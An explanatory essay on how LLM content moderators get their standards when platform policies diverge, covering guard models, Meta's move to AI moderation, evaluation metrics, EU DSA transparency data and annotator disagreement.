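# Which policy an LLM content moderator should follow when platforms disagree

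## What an LLM moderator does and where its standard comes from

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform will carry and acting on the rest. Each platform writes a policy containing its rules and their definitions, exceptions and enforcement details. Human reviewers and software both apply the policy. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, dates the use of machine-learning classifiers in moderation to around 2016. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a growing part of the work. An LLM moderator is an LLM that decides, or advises on, whether a post breaks a rule.

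Platforms publish different rules, so the same post can be allowed on one site and removed from another, with both decisions correct. An LLM moderator still has to return an answer, and the standard it applies comes partly from the site's policy and partly from choices other people made earlier, often for a different site.

### From a post to an appeal

Detection is how a platform finds posts that might break its policy. Users report posts, and software scans them. Reviewing everything carefully would take too many resources, so platforms often use a fast filter to select posts for a slower, more careful judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this arrangement in the company's own products. Small, fast classifiers pick out content on topics such as biology or self-harm, and a slower reasoning model then examines it. Even with this filter, safety reasoning used as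 much as 16 percent of total computing power in some of the company's launches.

The verdict is whether a post breaks a particular rule. The action is what the platform does about it, which may be to remove the post, label it, demote it so that fewer people see it, or do nothing. The verdict need not determine the final action. *Toxic Comments*, from Coral Project's older documentation for the commenting tool Talk, describes a system that warns a writer when a comment's toxicity score exceeds a set threshold and lets them rephrase it. If the new version still scores too high, the software holds it until a human moderator decides whether to publish it.

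The last step is the appeal, in which the user contests the decision and someone reviews it. According to Bernard, Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School and collaborators found that people rated LLMs below humans as moderators but trusted the process more when LLMs explained decisions to them.

### One comment on three sites

Suppose a user writes "Did your barber lose a bet, or did you?" under a photograph of a stranger, and three sites have to judge the comment.

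| Site | Rule | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum for mutual roasting | Mock anyone who has posted a photo and asked for it; leave everyone else alone | Allowed | The person in the photo never asked |
| General discussion site | Be civil; do not insult other people | Breaks the rule | An exception for jokes about appearance |
| Site that bans only sustained harassment | No repeated hostility toward the same person | Allowed | The user keeps it up for a week |

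Every verdict in the table is correct. The table shows policy divergence, in which two correctly applied policies give different verdicts on the same post. The facts a moderator needs also differ by site. A moderator on the roasting forum must know whether the person in the photo invited the joke, and a moderator on the harassment-only site must know what else the same user has posted. The comment's wording is almost enough to decide the case only on the civility site, but the moderator there has to recognise a joke as an insult, and that is not trivial. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

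### Classifiers, guard models and general models

A fixed-category classifier sorts posts into set categories, such as insult or threat. Its developers collect thousands of examples, have people label them, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The model isn't given the policy text, so, as OpenAI explains, it has to infer the policy from what the flagged examples have in common. The best-known case is Perspective API, a free service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", as well as separate scores for attributes such as insults, threats and profanity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

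Perspective gives the haircut comment the same score on all three sites because it scores only the text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the service's basic flaws, since whether people find a comment toxic depends on who is speaking, to whom and under which local norms. A site can raise or lower its threshold, but it can't use a threshold to set conditions such as "unless the person asked for it" or "only if it goes on for a week".

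A guard model is a smaller model, usually a language model, trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared several and found that they incorporate policies in quite different ways. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses 14 hazard categories that an industry and academic group drew up, and returns a safety flag with the category. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a taxonomy of harms behind its training data but outputs only yes or no, so nobody can trace a verdict to a category. Its makers also designed it mainly for conversations between people and chatbots, which is a different task from moderating a comment section. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy along with the content and returns a probability that the content violates it.

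ShieldGemma is a guard model that already resembles the remaining kind, a general LLM that receives the policy as part of its instructions, an approach known as policy-as-prompt. OpenAI trained a variant for this use, gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Models that take the policy as an input each time they judge are policy-conditioned. The roasting forum and the civility site could run the same model with different policies and, if it works, get different verdicts on the haircut. A platform can then change a rule by editing the policy, whereas a classifier would need retraining. This approach takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

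### How far the change had gone by late 2026

Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will offer no help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that more than 1,000 partners use Perspective almost two billion times a day. Some of them have an obvious replacement. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, users asking about the service learned of an LLM feature that does the same work and adapts to "the specificities of each community".

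The bigger change is at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2025, Meta began using LLMs for second opinions on some content, and TikTok announced that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI. Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for content enforcement across its apps, once each had consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new tools run on large language models. Meta reported that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. People will still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

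LLMs have already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which draws on the Financial Times. Meta plans for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that some staff objected to the pace. It also reports Meta's response that, in tests since March, its language models had made 13 percent fewer errors than humans and caught 10 percent more violations. Calculating such figures requires a reference verdict for every test post, so the standard came from whoever supplied those verdicts.

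Meta also said that the shift would not change its Community Standards, the policy for its apps. The text may well stay the same, but Meta is replacing the moderator, which could change what the rules cover in practice. A rule against insults, for example, covers whatever the moderator treats as an insult.

### Where a standard enters

A model learns a standard from its training data whether or not anyone wrote one down. Perspective's published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions to the people labelling the training data required only one or the other. The haircut comment on the roasting forum is rude but nobody leaves over it, so it meets the labelling instructions but not the published definition, and the model learned from the labels. No one at Sony PlayStation had adopted a rule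 against celebrating an identity, but Bernard reports that classifiers trained on past moderation decisions there marked friendly mentions of protected groups as likely discrimination, because those groups had mostly appeared in the old data as targets of abuse.

The data behind a moderation model can also change when the site using it has changed nothing. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a changelog. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a well-known collection of test prompts with a later version of Perspective. Around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent.

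The standard can also come from the provider's own rules. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers content that demeans people for "sensitive, personal characteristics". A haircut is not one of those, so on a faithful reading the comment does not fall under that category, even if the general site considers it uncivil. In a general LLM, the provider's rules are harder to locate. Training leaves the model with a default, the judgement of harm it falls back on when it has no policy or does not follow the one it has. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told a 2025 conference that the model he had built for moderation was less swayed by prior conceptions than the leading general ones. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the complaint is reasonable, because a model trained to be kind may struggle to apply the roasting forum's rules.

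A site expects to set its standard through the policy text, which gives it the most control. Chance and Chang, who tested how moderators handle slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, could steer only the systems that take their policy in the prompt. Even in those systems, adding definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A site can also use a policy written by someone else. OpenAI released ready-made policies, formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). A small site that uses one of them adopts OpenAI's view of what is suitable for teenagers.

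Examples can also convey part of a platform's standard. A Google engineer at that 2025 conference described an AI rater that vets social media posts for a search feature, using a prompt with clear positive and negative examples for each topic. An earlier moderation decision used as an example is a precedent. Ten approved jokes from the roasting forum would give a model a good deal of detail about mocking haircuts that the forum's one-line rule leaves out, but the same jokes would mislead it on the civility site.

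Moderation also requires a threshold for action. If a classifier gives the haircut comment 0.75, Talk's default threshold of 0.8 lets it through, while a site that had chosen 0.7 would hold it. This technical-looking choice decides what people may say, and it is easy to hide. Chance and Chang note that OpenAI's moderation service publishes its categories but not the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable scores. Perspective's scores had no fixed meaning to guide the choice, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section.

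A site can set its own policy text, examples and threshold, but it usually can't change the training data or the provider's rules. One model may also serve all three of the invented sites at once. When the sites' policies conflict, the obvious candidate for the standard that all these components should serve is the stated standard, meaning the specific version of the policy text that the operator declares the moderator to apply. That choice raises the question of whether a site's rules are legitimate enough to deserve deference, and the empirical question of whether a model will follow them, which takes some arithmetic to answer.

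### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Suppose the civility site receives 1,000 comments, of which 100 break its rule. Its moderator flags 120, and 80 of those are violations. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of violations that the moderator catches, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Raising the threshold for action generally raises precision and lowers recall.

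Plain accuracy is a poor guide here, because this moderator gets 940 of the 1,000 comments right and one that never flagged anything would still get 900. An error rate also depends on what it is a share of. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports, under "enforcement precision," that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of all content, most of which was never in question. If the civility site removes everything its moderator flags, its error rate on Meta's measure is 4 percent (40 of 1,000 comments), even though a third of its removals are mistakes.

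F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For the civility site it is 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a moderator cannot get a high F1 by neglecting one of them. Flagging all 1,000 comments would give perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, for an F1 of 0.18.

Precision, recall and F1 all depend on whose verdicts count as correct. Suppose the same 120 flags are judged by the harassment-only rule. If 10 of the 1,000 comments belong to a sustained campaign, and all 10 were flagged, recall rises to 1.0, precision drops to 0.08 and F1 drops to 0.15. A similar difference in standards may explain a result from Hartmann and colleagues, in which Perspective's scores on tweets by members of the US Congress reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human judgements of political incivility, whatever the threshold.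 A moderator that caught half the incivility and was wrong in three flags out of four would score about the same. But Jigsaw built Perspective to detect toxicity, and F1 alone cannot show whether it detects incivility poorly or detects something else well.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, whether two people or a person and a model, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 comments. Both flag 20, both pass 60, and they disagree on 20, with each reviewer flagging ten that the other passes. They agree 80 percent of the time. Each flags 30 percent, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is 0.22 ÷ 0.42, or 0.52. If each reviewer instead flagged only ten comments,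 with no overlap, both would pass the same 80 and they would still agree 80 percent of the time. But chance agreement would rise to 0.82, and kappa would fall to −0.11. Kappa doesn't measure whether the judgments are correct, so two reviewers who misread the civility rule in the same way would score 1.

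## How platforms differ in their rules and in what they report removing

A comment can stay up on one site and disappear from another because the sites have different rules, or because one of them failed to enforce a rule they share. Choosing a policy for an LLM moderator addresses only the difference in rules. If a site misses half the comments that break its policy, giving its moderator another site's policy won't help it find them.

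### Policy divergence and enforcement divergence

V(P, x) is the verdict a moderator reaches on post x when they apply policy P correctly and know the relevant facts. Policy divergence between A and B means that V(A, x) and V(B, x) differ, as they do for the haircut comment under the policies of the civility site and the roasting forum.

Enforcement divergence is a difference in what platforms do when V(A, x) and V(B, x) are the same. Suppose another discussion site copies the civility rule word for word. On the original site, somebody reports the haircut comment and a moderator removes it. On the copy, nobody reports it, no filter catches it, and it stays up. The definition also covers separate posts on different sites if they are alike in every respect that the rules mention. It doesn't cover a joke about a stranger's hair and an identically worded joke about the hair of someone who asked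 for the joke.

Outcomes alone don't reveal which kind of divergence has occurred, or whether any has.

| | The sites act alike | The sites act differently |
|---|---|---|
| Rules give the same verdict | Both civility sites remove the comment | One civility site removes it and the other never notices it |
| Rules give different verdicts | The civility site misses the joke, so the comment stays up there and on the roasting forum | The civility site removes it and the roasting forum leaves it up |

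An outside observer can see which column applies but not which row. If the civility site misses the joke, its mistake hides the difference between its rule and the forum's.

### What can differ between two written rules

Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet*, collected the moderation policies of 43 of the largest English-language platforms that carry users' posts, from Facebook and Reddit to Etsy and Pornhub. The policies they quote differ in scope, definition, threshold, exceptions and penalty. The texts date from May to July 2023. Meta changed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, and X has changed much of Twitter's policy, so the quotations show how rules can vary but are poor evidence of what any one platform forbids today.

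Scope is the range of subjects a policy covers. Etsy told its sellers to avoid vague claims such as "eco-friendly", and Twitch explained how to perform a cover song during a live stream. Neither rule would be much use on the other site. Since a policy generally permits what it doesn't mention, two platforms can reach different verdicts without disagreeing if one of them never had a reason to write the rule.

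Two platforms can forbid something under the same name but define it differently, so a post that breaks one platform's rule may be allowed under the other's. Quora defined hate speech as a serious attack on people over characteristics that included caste and serious medical conditions. A platform that used the same definition but left caste off the list would allow an attack based on caste. Facebook defined misinformation as content with a claim that "an authoritative third party" had determined to be false. Under that definition, a false post isn't misinformation until such a party has determined that its claim is false, so its classification can change even if the post and the policy stay the same.

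The words "serious" in Quora's definition and "sustained" in the harassment-only site's rule are both thresholds. Schaffner and colleagues borrow a legal distinction between a standard, such as "don't drive too fast", and a rule, such as a limit of 65 miles an hour. Many thresholds in platform policies are standards. Twitch said that it would weigh a number of factors to determine the intent and context of hateful conduct. This gives a moderator things to look for but no point at which to act, so two platforms could adopt the same wording and still act at different points.

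Exceptions permit posts that would otherwise break a rule. LinkedIn said it might label rather than remove posts that evoke hateful rhetoric, including slurs, if a member was countering such speech, reclaiming a slur or describing their own experience of prejudice. TikTok said it might leave up posts that broke its election rules if they were newsworthy. Consent is a similar exception on the roasting forum. A moderator needs more information to apply an exception than to apply the rule it qualifies. Leaving the exception out makes a policy easier to enforce but also harsher.

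Penalties vary widely between platforms. Twitter's listed responses ranged from limiting a post's visibility or keeping advertisements away from it to suspending the account. SpankBang, an adult video site, closed accounts after three copyright notices. Tumblr once emailed everyone who had followed accounts it had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, or had liked or shared their posts, and started a public list of the accounts' names.

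Penalties also fit awkwardly into the definitions above. If two sites agree that the haircut comment breaks the rule, but one policy prescribes a label and the other a suspension, the verdicts match. The difference therefore counts as enforcement divergence, even though each site is following its written policy. Penalties don't affect a comparison of verdicts, but they do affect a comparison of removals, because the site that uses labels will report none.

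### How much platforms write down

Schaffner and colleagues started with the 200 most popular websites on a list from June 2022 and kept those that host users' posts and operate mainly in English. Their software followed links from each site's terms, guidelines and help pages, searched for keywords on copyright infringement, harmful speech and misleading content, and gathered 8,514 pages. One researcher labelled each relevant passage by its purpose, for example as a definition, an exception or a route of appeal, and another checked the labels.

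Only 1,302 of the pages contained relevant policy text, about 30 per platform. They included advertising rules, seller policies and company blogs. Thirty-four platforms had dedicated community guidelines, and only 12 of those linked to them from the home page. A platform's policy is therefore seldom a single document, so someone has to decide which pages count and combine them before a human or LLM moderator can apply it.

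The pages also contained few definitions, and only 21 of the 43 platforms had any. Among passages describing what a platform moderates, definitions made up 7.5 percent for copyright, 6.6 percent for harmful speech and 2.3 percent for misleading content. The rest gave examples. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the researchers generally counted a passage as a definition only if it used a phrase such as "we define". Seventeen platforms had text for every component the researchers looked for, from the reasons for a rule to how to appeal. These included Facebook, YouTube and Pornhub, but none of the four news sites.

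Examples are easier to understand than definitions, but they leave more cases undecided. If a platform's list of forbidden insults doesn't mention haircuts, the platform may allow haircut jokes, or it may not have considered them. Two platforms with similar lists may also have quite different ideas about what the items have in common.

A later dataset, COMPARE, covers more platforms. Nahrgang, Weidmann and colleagues (2025), in *Written for Lawyers or Users?*, collected moderation policies from 132 popular social media platforms and measured the length, readability and semantic complexity of 89 sets of community guidelines. The largest platforms were the most likely to publish guidelines, and theirs tended to be the longest and most complex. Guidelines also seemed to get longer as new regulation arrived. Some of that regulation, including the EU's, encourages platforms to say what they prohibit,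 and they have apparently responded with texts that are harder to read.

The two studies measure the text of platforms' policies and show that it differs in length, structure and content, but neither counts the posts on which two policies would lead to different decisions. A long policy and a short one can lead to the same decision on nearly every comment people write, while a single exception can change the decision on thousands.

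### Where rules converge

Platforms come closest to sharing a rule on copyright, because the law sets most of it. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects platforms from liability if they take down material after a valid notice and have a policy for repeat infringers. GitHub told users that it exercised little discretion beyond checking that a notice met the minimum legal requirements. Schaffner and colleagues found that copyright accounted for 73.5 percent of the policy text that cited legal requirements as the reason for moderating, and 75.3 percent of the text about appeals.

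United States law regulates harmful speech and misleading content much less than it regulates copyright. When platforms gave a reason for moderating these two subjects, they cited the community's values or safety more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for copyright. Communities have different values, so rules based on those values can differ more. Facebook conceded that it could not write a comprehensive list of prohibited misinformation, since what is true one minute may not be true the next.

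National law can add a standard that platforms share. Instagram said that when people reported a post under Germany's former network enforcement law, its reviewers checked the post against Instagram's own guidelines and, if it passed, against the law. German law could therefore apply to the same post on any large platform, but only after each company had checked it against its own rules.

Platforms also share collections of known child sexual abuse images and terrorist material. A platform that matches uploads against such a collection adopts someone else's earlier decision about the items in it. Schaffner and colleagues did not study rules on child abuse images, so their data can't show how closely the wording of those rules agrees across platforms.

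Rules also vary by type of service. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, split 447 policy documents from 31 large services into passages and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to assign each passage to categories of harm. Rules on unsafe products were prominent in the terms of online marketplaces and almost absent from those of adult sites. Rules on civic discourse and elections were prominent in the terms of Meta's services, but the model found none in those of adult sites, Booking.com or Wikipedia. Data protection appeared across all types of service, plausibly because the EU's privacy law has standardised the wording.

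The model's precision was only 0.30 on 75 passages that one of the authors labelled by hand, so the exact shares deserve little weight. Labelling mistakes are less likely to explain contrasts as large as the one between marketplaces and adult sites. Even a real gap in the text can mislead. The model found nothing about scams in Wikipedia's nine documents, but it would be rash to conclude that Wikipedia allows them.

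### How a removal reaches the EU's database

The DSA Transparency Database is a large public record that researchers can use to compare what platforms do, beyond what their written rules say. The European Commission runs it under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU began filing in September 2023, and smaller ones had to file from February 2024.

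When a platform restricts something, for example by removing a post, reducing its visibility or suspending an account, it must send the affected user a statement of reasons. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) lists what the law requires in the statement: the action taken, the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation to find the content or decide the case, and how the user can contest the decision. The platform also files the statement as an entry in the database "without undue delay", and the Commission makes it public.

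The filed version is a form with 35 fields. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) describes the main fields, which record the platform, the type of content, the restriction, the ground (illegal, or incompatible with the platform's terms), the category of violation, and the role of automation. The category comes from a fixed list, which now has 17 values. The form omits the post for privacy reasons, and platforms don't have to give the post's language.

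Suppose the civility site removed the haircut comment in the EU. Its form would show that the site removed a text for being incompatible with its terms. The site might choose the category "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which would be true because breaking any of a site's rules also breaks its terms. Ranucci and colleagues point out that this catch-all is defined in a way that overlaps with the specific categories. Its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, for instance, although protection of minors is a separate category. The form has no rule for choosing between two categories that both apply.

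Nobody reading the civility site's entry could tell that the comment was a joke or that it was about hair. The roasting forum left the same comment up, so it would have no entry. The database contains only restrictions, but a comparison of rules would also need the posts that a platform saw and decided to allow.

### What the filings show

An early analysis by Drolsbach and Pröllochs covered 156 million statements from eight social media platforms between 25 September and 25 November 2023. The platforms cited their own terms in 99.80 percent of the statements and illegality in 0.20 percent. This is perhaps the most important number in the database for choosing a moderator's standard, because it means platforms justify almost everything they do to users' posts by private rules, even under a European law.

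Some of the restricted material in that 99.8 percent may also have been illegal. A threat can break both the criminal law and a platform's terms, and the terms are easier to cite because they don't vary from one EU country to another. LinkedIn and Pinterest have said they file such cases under their terms. Snapchat ticks a box for terms violations that are also illegal, and did so in 28.9 percent of cases in the second half of 2025. X, by contrast, gave illegality as the ground for every action it filed in the early sample. This looks more like a decision about what to file than a result of unusual rules, though X's rules may well be unusual.

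The same study found that platforms filed statements at very different rates. Over the two months, TikTok filed 0.67 per monthly user, more than 350 times X's rate, while Facebook filed 0.13 and Pinterest 0.10. The categories also differed. Sexual content accounted for 81 percent of Pinterest's statements, but the most common category across all eight platforms, at 49 percent, was content outside the "scope of platform service", a phrase that describes almost any rule a platform might have.

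Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, extended the period to the first 100 days, covering 353 million statements, and checked them against the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that moderation differed substantially between platforms and that a remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent, with X the worst case. They partly blamed the database, whose structure didn't always fit what platforms needed to report.

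Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements from the same eight platforms. Their article came out in September 2025, but the data run from 25 September 2023 to 25 January 2024 and cover the whole period that the two earlier studies examined. Because the three studies use overlapping records, they can't count as independent confirmation of one another. Papaevangelou and Votta's new finding is that platforms applied 99 percent of decisions uniformly across the EU and its associated countries, as one would expect if each company mostly enforces a single rulebook. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported any decisions specific to a territory.

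More data has not made the reasons much clearer. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and found no meaningful change in moderation around that year's European elections. An earlier version, *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025), investigated sudden spikes in the filings. TikTok suspended large numbers of accounts on 10 May 2024, but it described the reason so generally that the researchers couldn't tell whether the suspensions were related to the election. They could explain a LinkedIn spike that September because LinkedIn had used the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections. Its moderators had been removing comments from mid-July that contained election misinformation.

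### The database against the platforms' own reports

Platforms must also publish periodic transparency reports with totals for the decisions they file one by one. These totals should serve as a check on the database, but for the first two years each company used its own terms and categories. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) gives the example of Instagram, which counted "account terminations" in its reports and "account restrictions" in its filings. Software can't match the two counts unless someone first establishes whether the terms mean the same thing.

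The Commission's common template, which took effect on 1 July 2025, set the structure, terminology and file format of the reports. The Commission also adjusted the database to match. The first harmonised reports cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares them with all 630 million statements that the eight platforms filed for those six months. The table's two columns, which should agree, give the paper's counts, in millions, of actions that platforms took on their own initiative because content broke their terms.

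| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest each reported about as many actions as they filed in the database. YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions on users' content as it filed, although its two counts for advertisements nearly match, at 48.98 and 48.25 million. Anyone who relied on the database alone would conclude that YouTube hardly enforces its rules on users' videos and comments.

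Some errors make the database total higher than the report's, and others make it lower. For actions that followed notices of illegal content from the public, Snapchat had 1.76 million entries in the database and 2,961 in its report. X filed none in the database and reported 388,095. X's report was among the best of the eight, with a quality score of 4.67 out of 5, while its database filings earned the minimum score of 1. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams handle the report and the database.

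The template has made such comparisons possible on a large scale, but companies interpret its questions differently, so even completed fields may not be comparable. It calls for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation in each official EU language. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, Pinterest gave them by neither language nor country, and X covered seven of the 24 languages. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated.

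### Why removal counts do not reveal the rules

Suppose that every platform filed honestly. It would still be tempting, and wrong, to read a high number of removals as a sign of strict rules. Leaving mistakes aside, and assuming that a platform removes every violation it detects, the number in a public count is a product of four factors:

removals reported = posts × share violating × share detected × share reported

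The rule affects the product mainly through the share of posts that violate it. The invented sites show how little that settles.

| Site | Posts | Share violating | Share detected | Share reported | Removals reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civility site | 1,000,000 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Harassment-only site | 1,000,000 | 1% | 100% | 100% | 10,000 |
| Copy of the civility site | 1,000,000 | 10% | 80% | 100% | 80,000 |

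The civility site and the harassment-only site report the same number of removals, even though their rules are very different. Reported removals differ by a factor of eight between the civility site and its copy, which has the same rules.

Outsiders can't determine any of the four factors for real platforms. Researchers usually divide by the number of users because they lack the number of posts, and even user counts are doubtful. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. The unit counted also varies. More than three quarters of Meta's statements in late 2025 concerned accounts, and an account can hold one post or ten thousand.

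In the harmonised reports, Facebook put the recall of its automated systems at 0.52, Instagram at 0.73 and TikTok at 0.94. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 and an accuracy of 0.99 for users' content, which is possible only because so few posts break the rules. These are the companies' own figures, and calculating recall requires each company to estimate, by its own standard, how many violations it missed. YouTube's database entries for actions it took on its own initiative against users' content amount to less than 1 percent of the number in its report.

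The share of posts that violate a rule isn't a reliable measure of how strict the rule is either, because it depends on who is posting. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) describes a possible "market for rules", in which people choose the platform whose rules suit them. People who want to insult strangers may leave the civility site for a platform with looser rules. The civility site could then have few removals because its rule is known to be strict. If its owners relaxed the rule, removals might rise as those users returned.

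Removal counts also include mistakes, which reflect the moderator rather than the rule. In the earlier precision calculation, a third of the civility site's removals were mistakes.

Facebook and Instagram come close to a test of whether differences in rules explain differences in reported removals, because they share guidelines, procedures, infrastructure and moderators, according to Trujillo and colleagues in 2026. Yet in the second half of 2025 Facebook filed 0.70 statements per user and Instagram 0.18, a ratio of almost four to one. Older figures from Tessa and colleagues show that the ratio of total statements has also reversed. In the database's first 100 days Facebook filed nearly ten times as many statements as Instagram, 79.1 million against 8.1 million. From March to October 2024 Instagram filed more, 300.8 million against 260.2 million. By late 2025 Facebook was ahead again by about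 three and a half to one. It's hard to believe that changes in the rules of two platforms owned by the same company explain both reversals in two years.

The size of a platform's removal count, or its ratio to another platform's count, can't establish that their policies differ. But a sudden jump in one platform's count can lead researchers to a change in enforcement, as it did with LinkedIn's election comments.

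### Judging the same posts under both policies

To find out whether two policies diverge, researchers have to apply both to the same posts. They can draw a sample of posts, with the context that either policy makes relevant, have readers judge each post under both policies, and count the posts on which the verdicts differ. Using the same posts keeps differences between the platforms' users from affecting the comparison. Differences in detection and reporting don't affect it either, because the readers see every post in the sample.

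Of the 1,000 comments from the civility site, 100 were uncivil and 10 belonged to a campaign of harassment. If those 10 were also uncivil, the civility policy and the harassment-only policy disagree about 90 comments, or 9 percent of the sample. That percentage depends on the sample as well as the policies, and it would be much higher for a sample from the roasting forum. A fair comparison would therefore use posts from both platforms and report the results for each platform separately.

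The same verdicts can also help measure enforcement divergence, using identical posts that some people publish on several platforms. If two platforms' policies both forbid a post but only one platform has removed it, the platforms differ in enforcement. The Transparency Database can't supply the sample for either test because it contains neither the restricted posts nor the ones that platforms left up.

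People can read the same platform guidelines and disagree about what they prohibit. *Does the Community Understand the Community Guidelines?* (Quint, Theocharis and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which participants were randomly assigned to judge whether posts violated the guidelines of 10 platforms. Their interpretations were inconsistent, especially for platforms with longer guidelines. In a second experiment, shortening Meta's guidelines without making the rules less complicated did not reduce disagreement about what Meta moderates. The number and difficulty of the rules may therefore matter more than the length of the guidelines.

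Nahrgang and colleagues found that the largest platforms had the longest guidelines, so the policies most people want to compare are probably among the hardest to compare reliably. A study therefore needs several readers for each policy, to check whether disagreement between policies is clearly larger than disagreement among readers of the same policy. If two people applying the civility rule disagree about 60 of the 1,000 comments, then 90 disagreements between one reader of the civility rule and one reader of the harassment rule are weak evidence that the policies differ.

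## What it means when annotators disagree

Annotators, or raters, label posts to train or test a moderator. Two annotators applying the civility rule might disagree about 60 of 1,000 comments because one of them was tired, because the rule doesn't say whether a joke can be an insult, or because they have different ideas about how much mockery a stranger should put up with. Kappa could be the same in all three cases, but the cause matters because an LLM moderator learns from the annotators' labels or has to match them.

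### Error, unclear rules and different values

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, call the three causes of disagreement operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. Training and quality control reduce operational failures, and clearer wording helps when the policy is ambiguous. Neither resolves a difference in values, which requires a decision about whose values count.

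| Cause | Why two annotators differ on the haircut comment | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | One of them misclicked | The same person labels the comment again later | The answer changes |
| Unclear rule | One assumes that jokes are exempt, and the rule doesn't say | Rewrite the rule to settle the point, then collect new labels | Most of the disagreement disappears |
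| Different values | One thinks mocking a stranger's looks is harmless | Compare groups of annotators | Groups differ consistently, and by more than their own members do |

Having annotators label the same items twice takes few resources, but researchers rarely do it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a survey of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which 56 reported whether annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. One of the ten researchers they interviewed about annotation projects doubted that anyone had ever checked this. There is also no accepted waiting time between the two rounds of labelling.

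The test catches slips and guesses but not consistent misunderstandings. Oesterling and colleagues trained a small, readable model on each annotator's labels and compared it with a model of expert labels. Each annotator's model showed which combinations of features led that person to call something unsafe. The annotators were supposed to judge a chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe when the user had written something harmful, even if the reply was fine. They would presumably make the same mistake a month later.

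To find out whether its rule is unclear, the civility site could write two clearer versions, one that counts jokes about appearance as insults and one that exempts them, and give each to different annotators. If nearly everyone follows the version they receive, the original wording caused the disagreement. If some people still flag jokes that their version exempts, their own values are affecting their labels.

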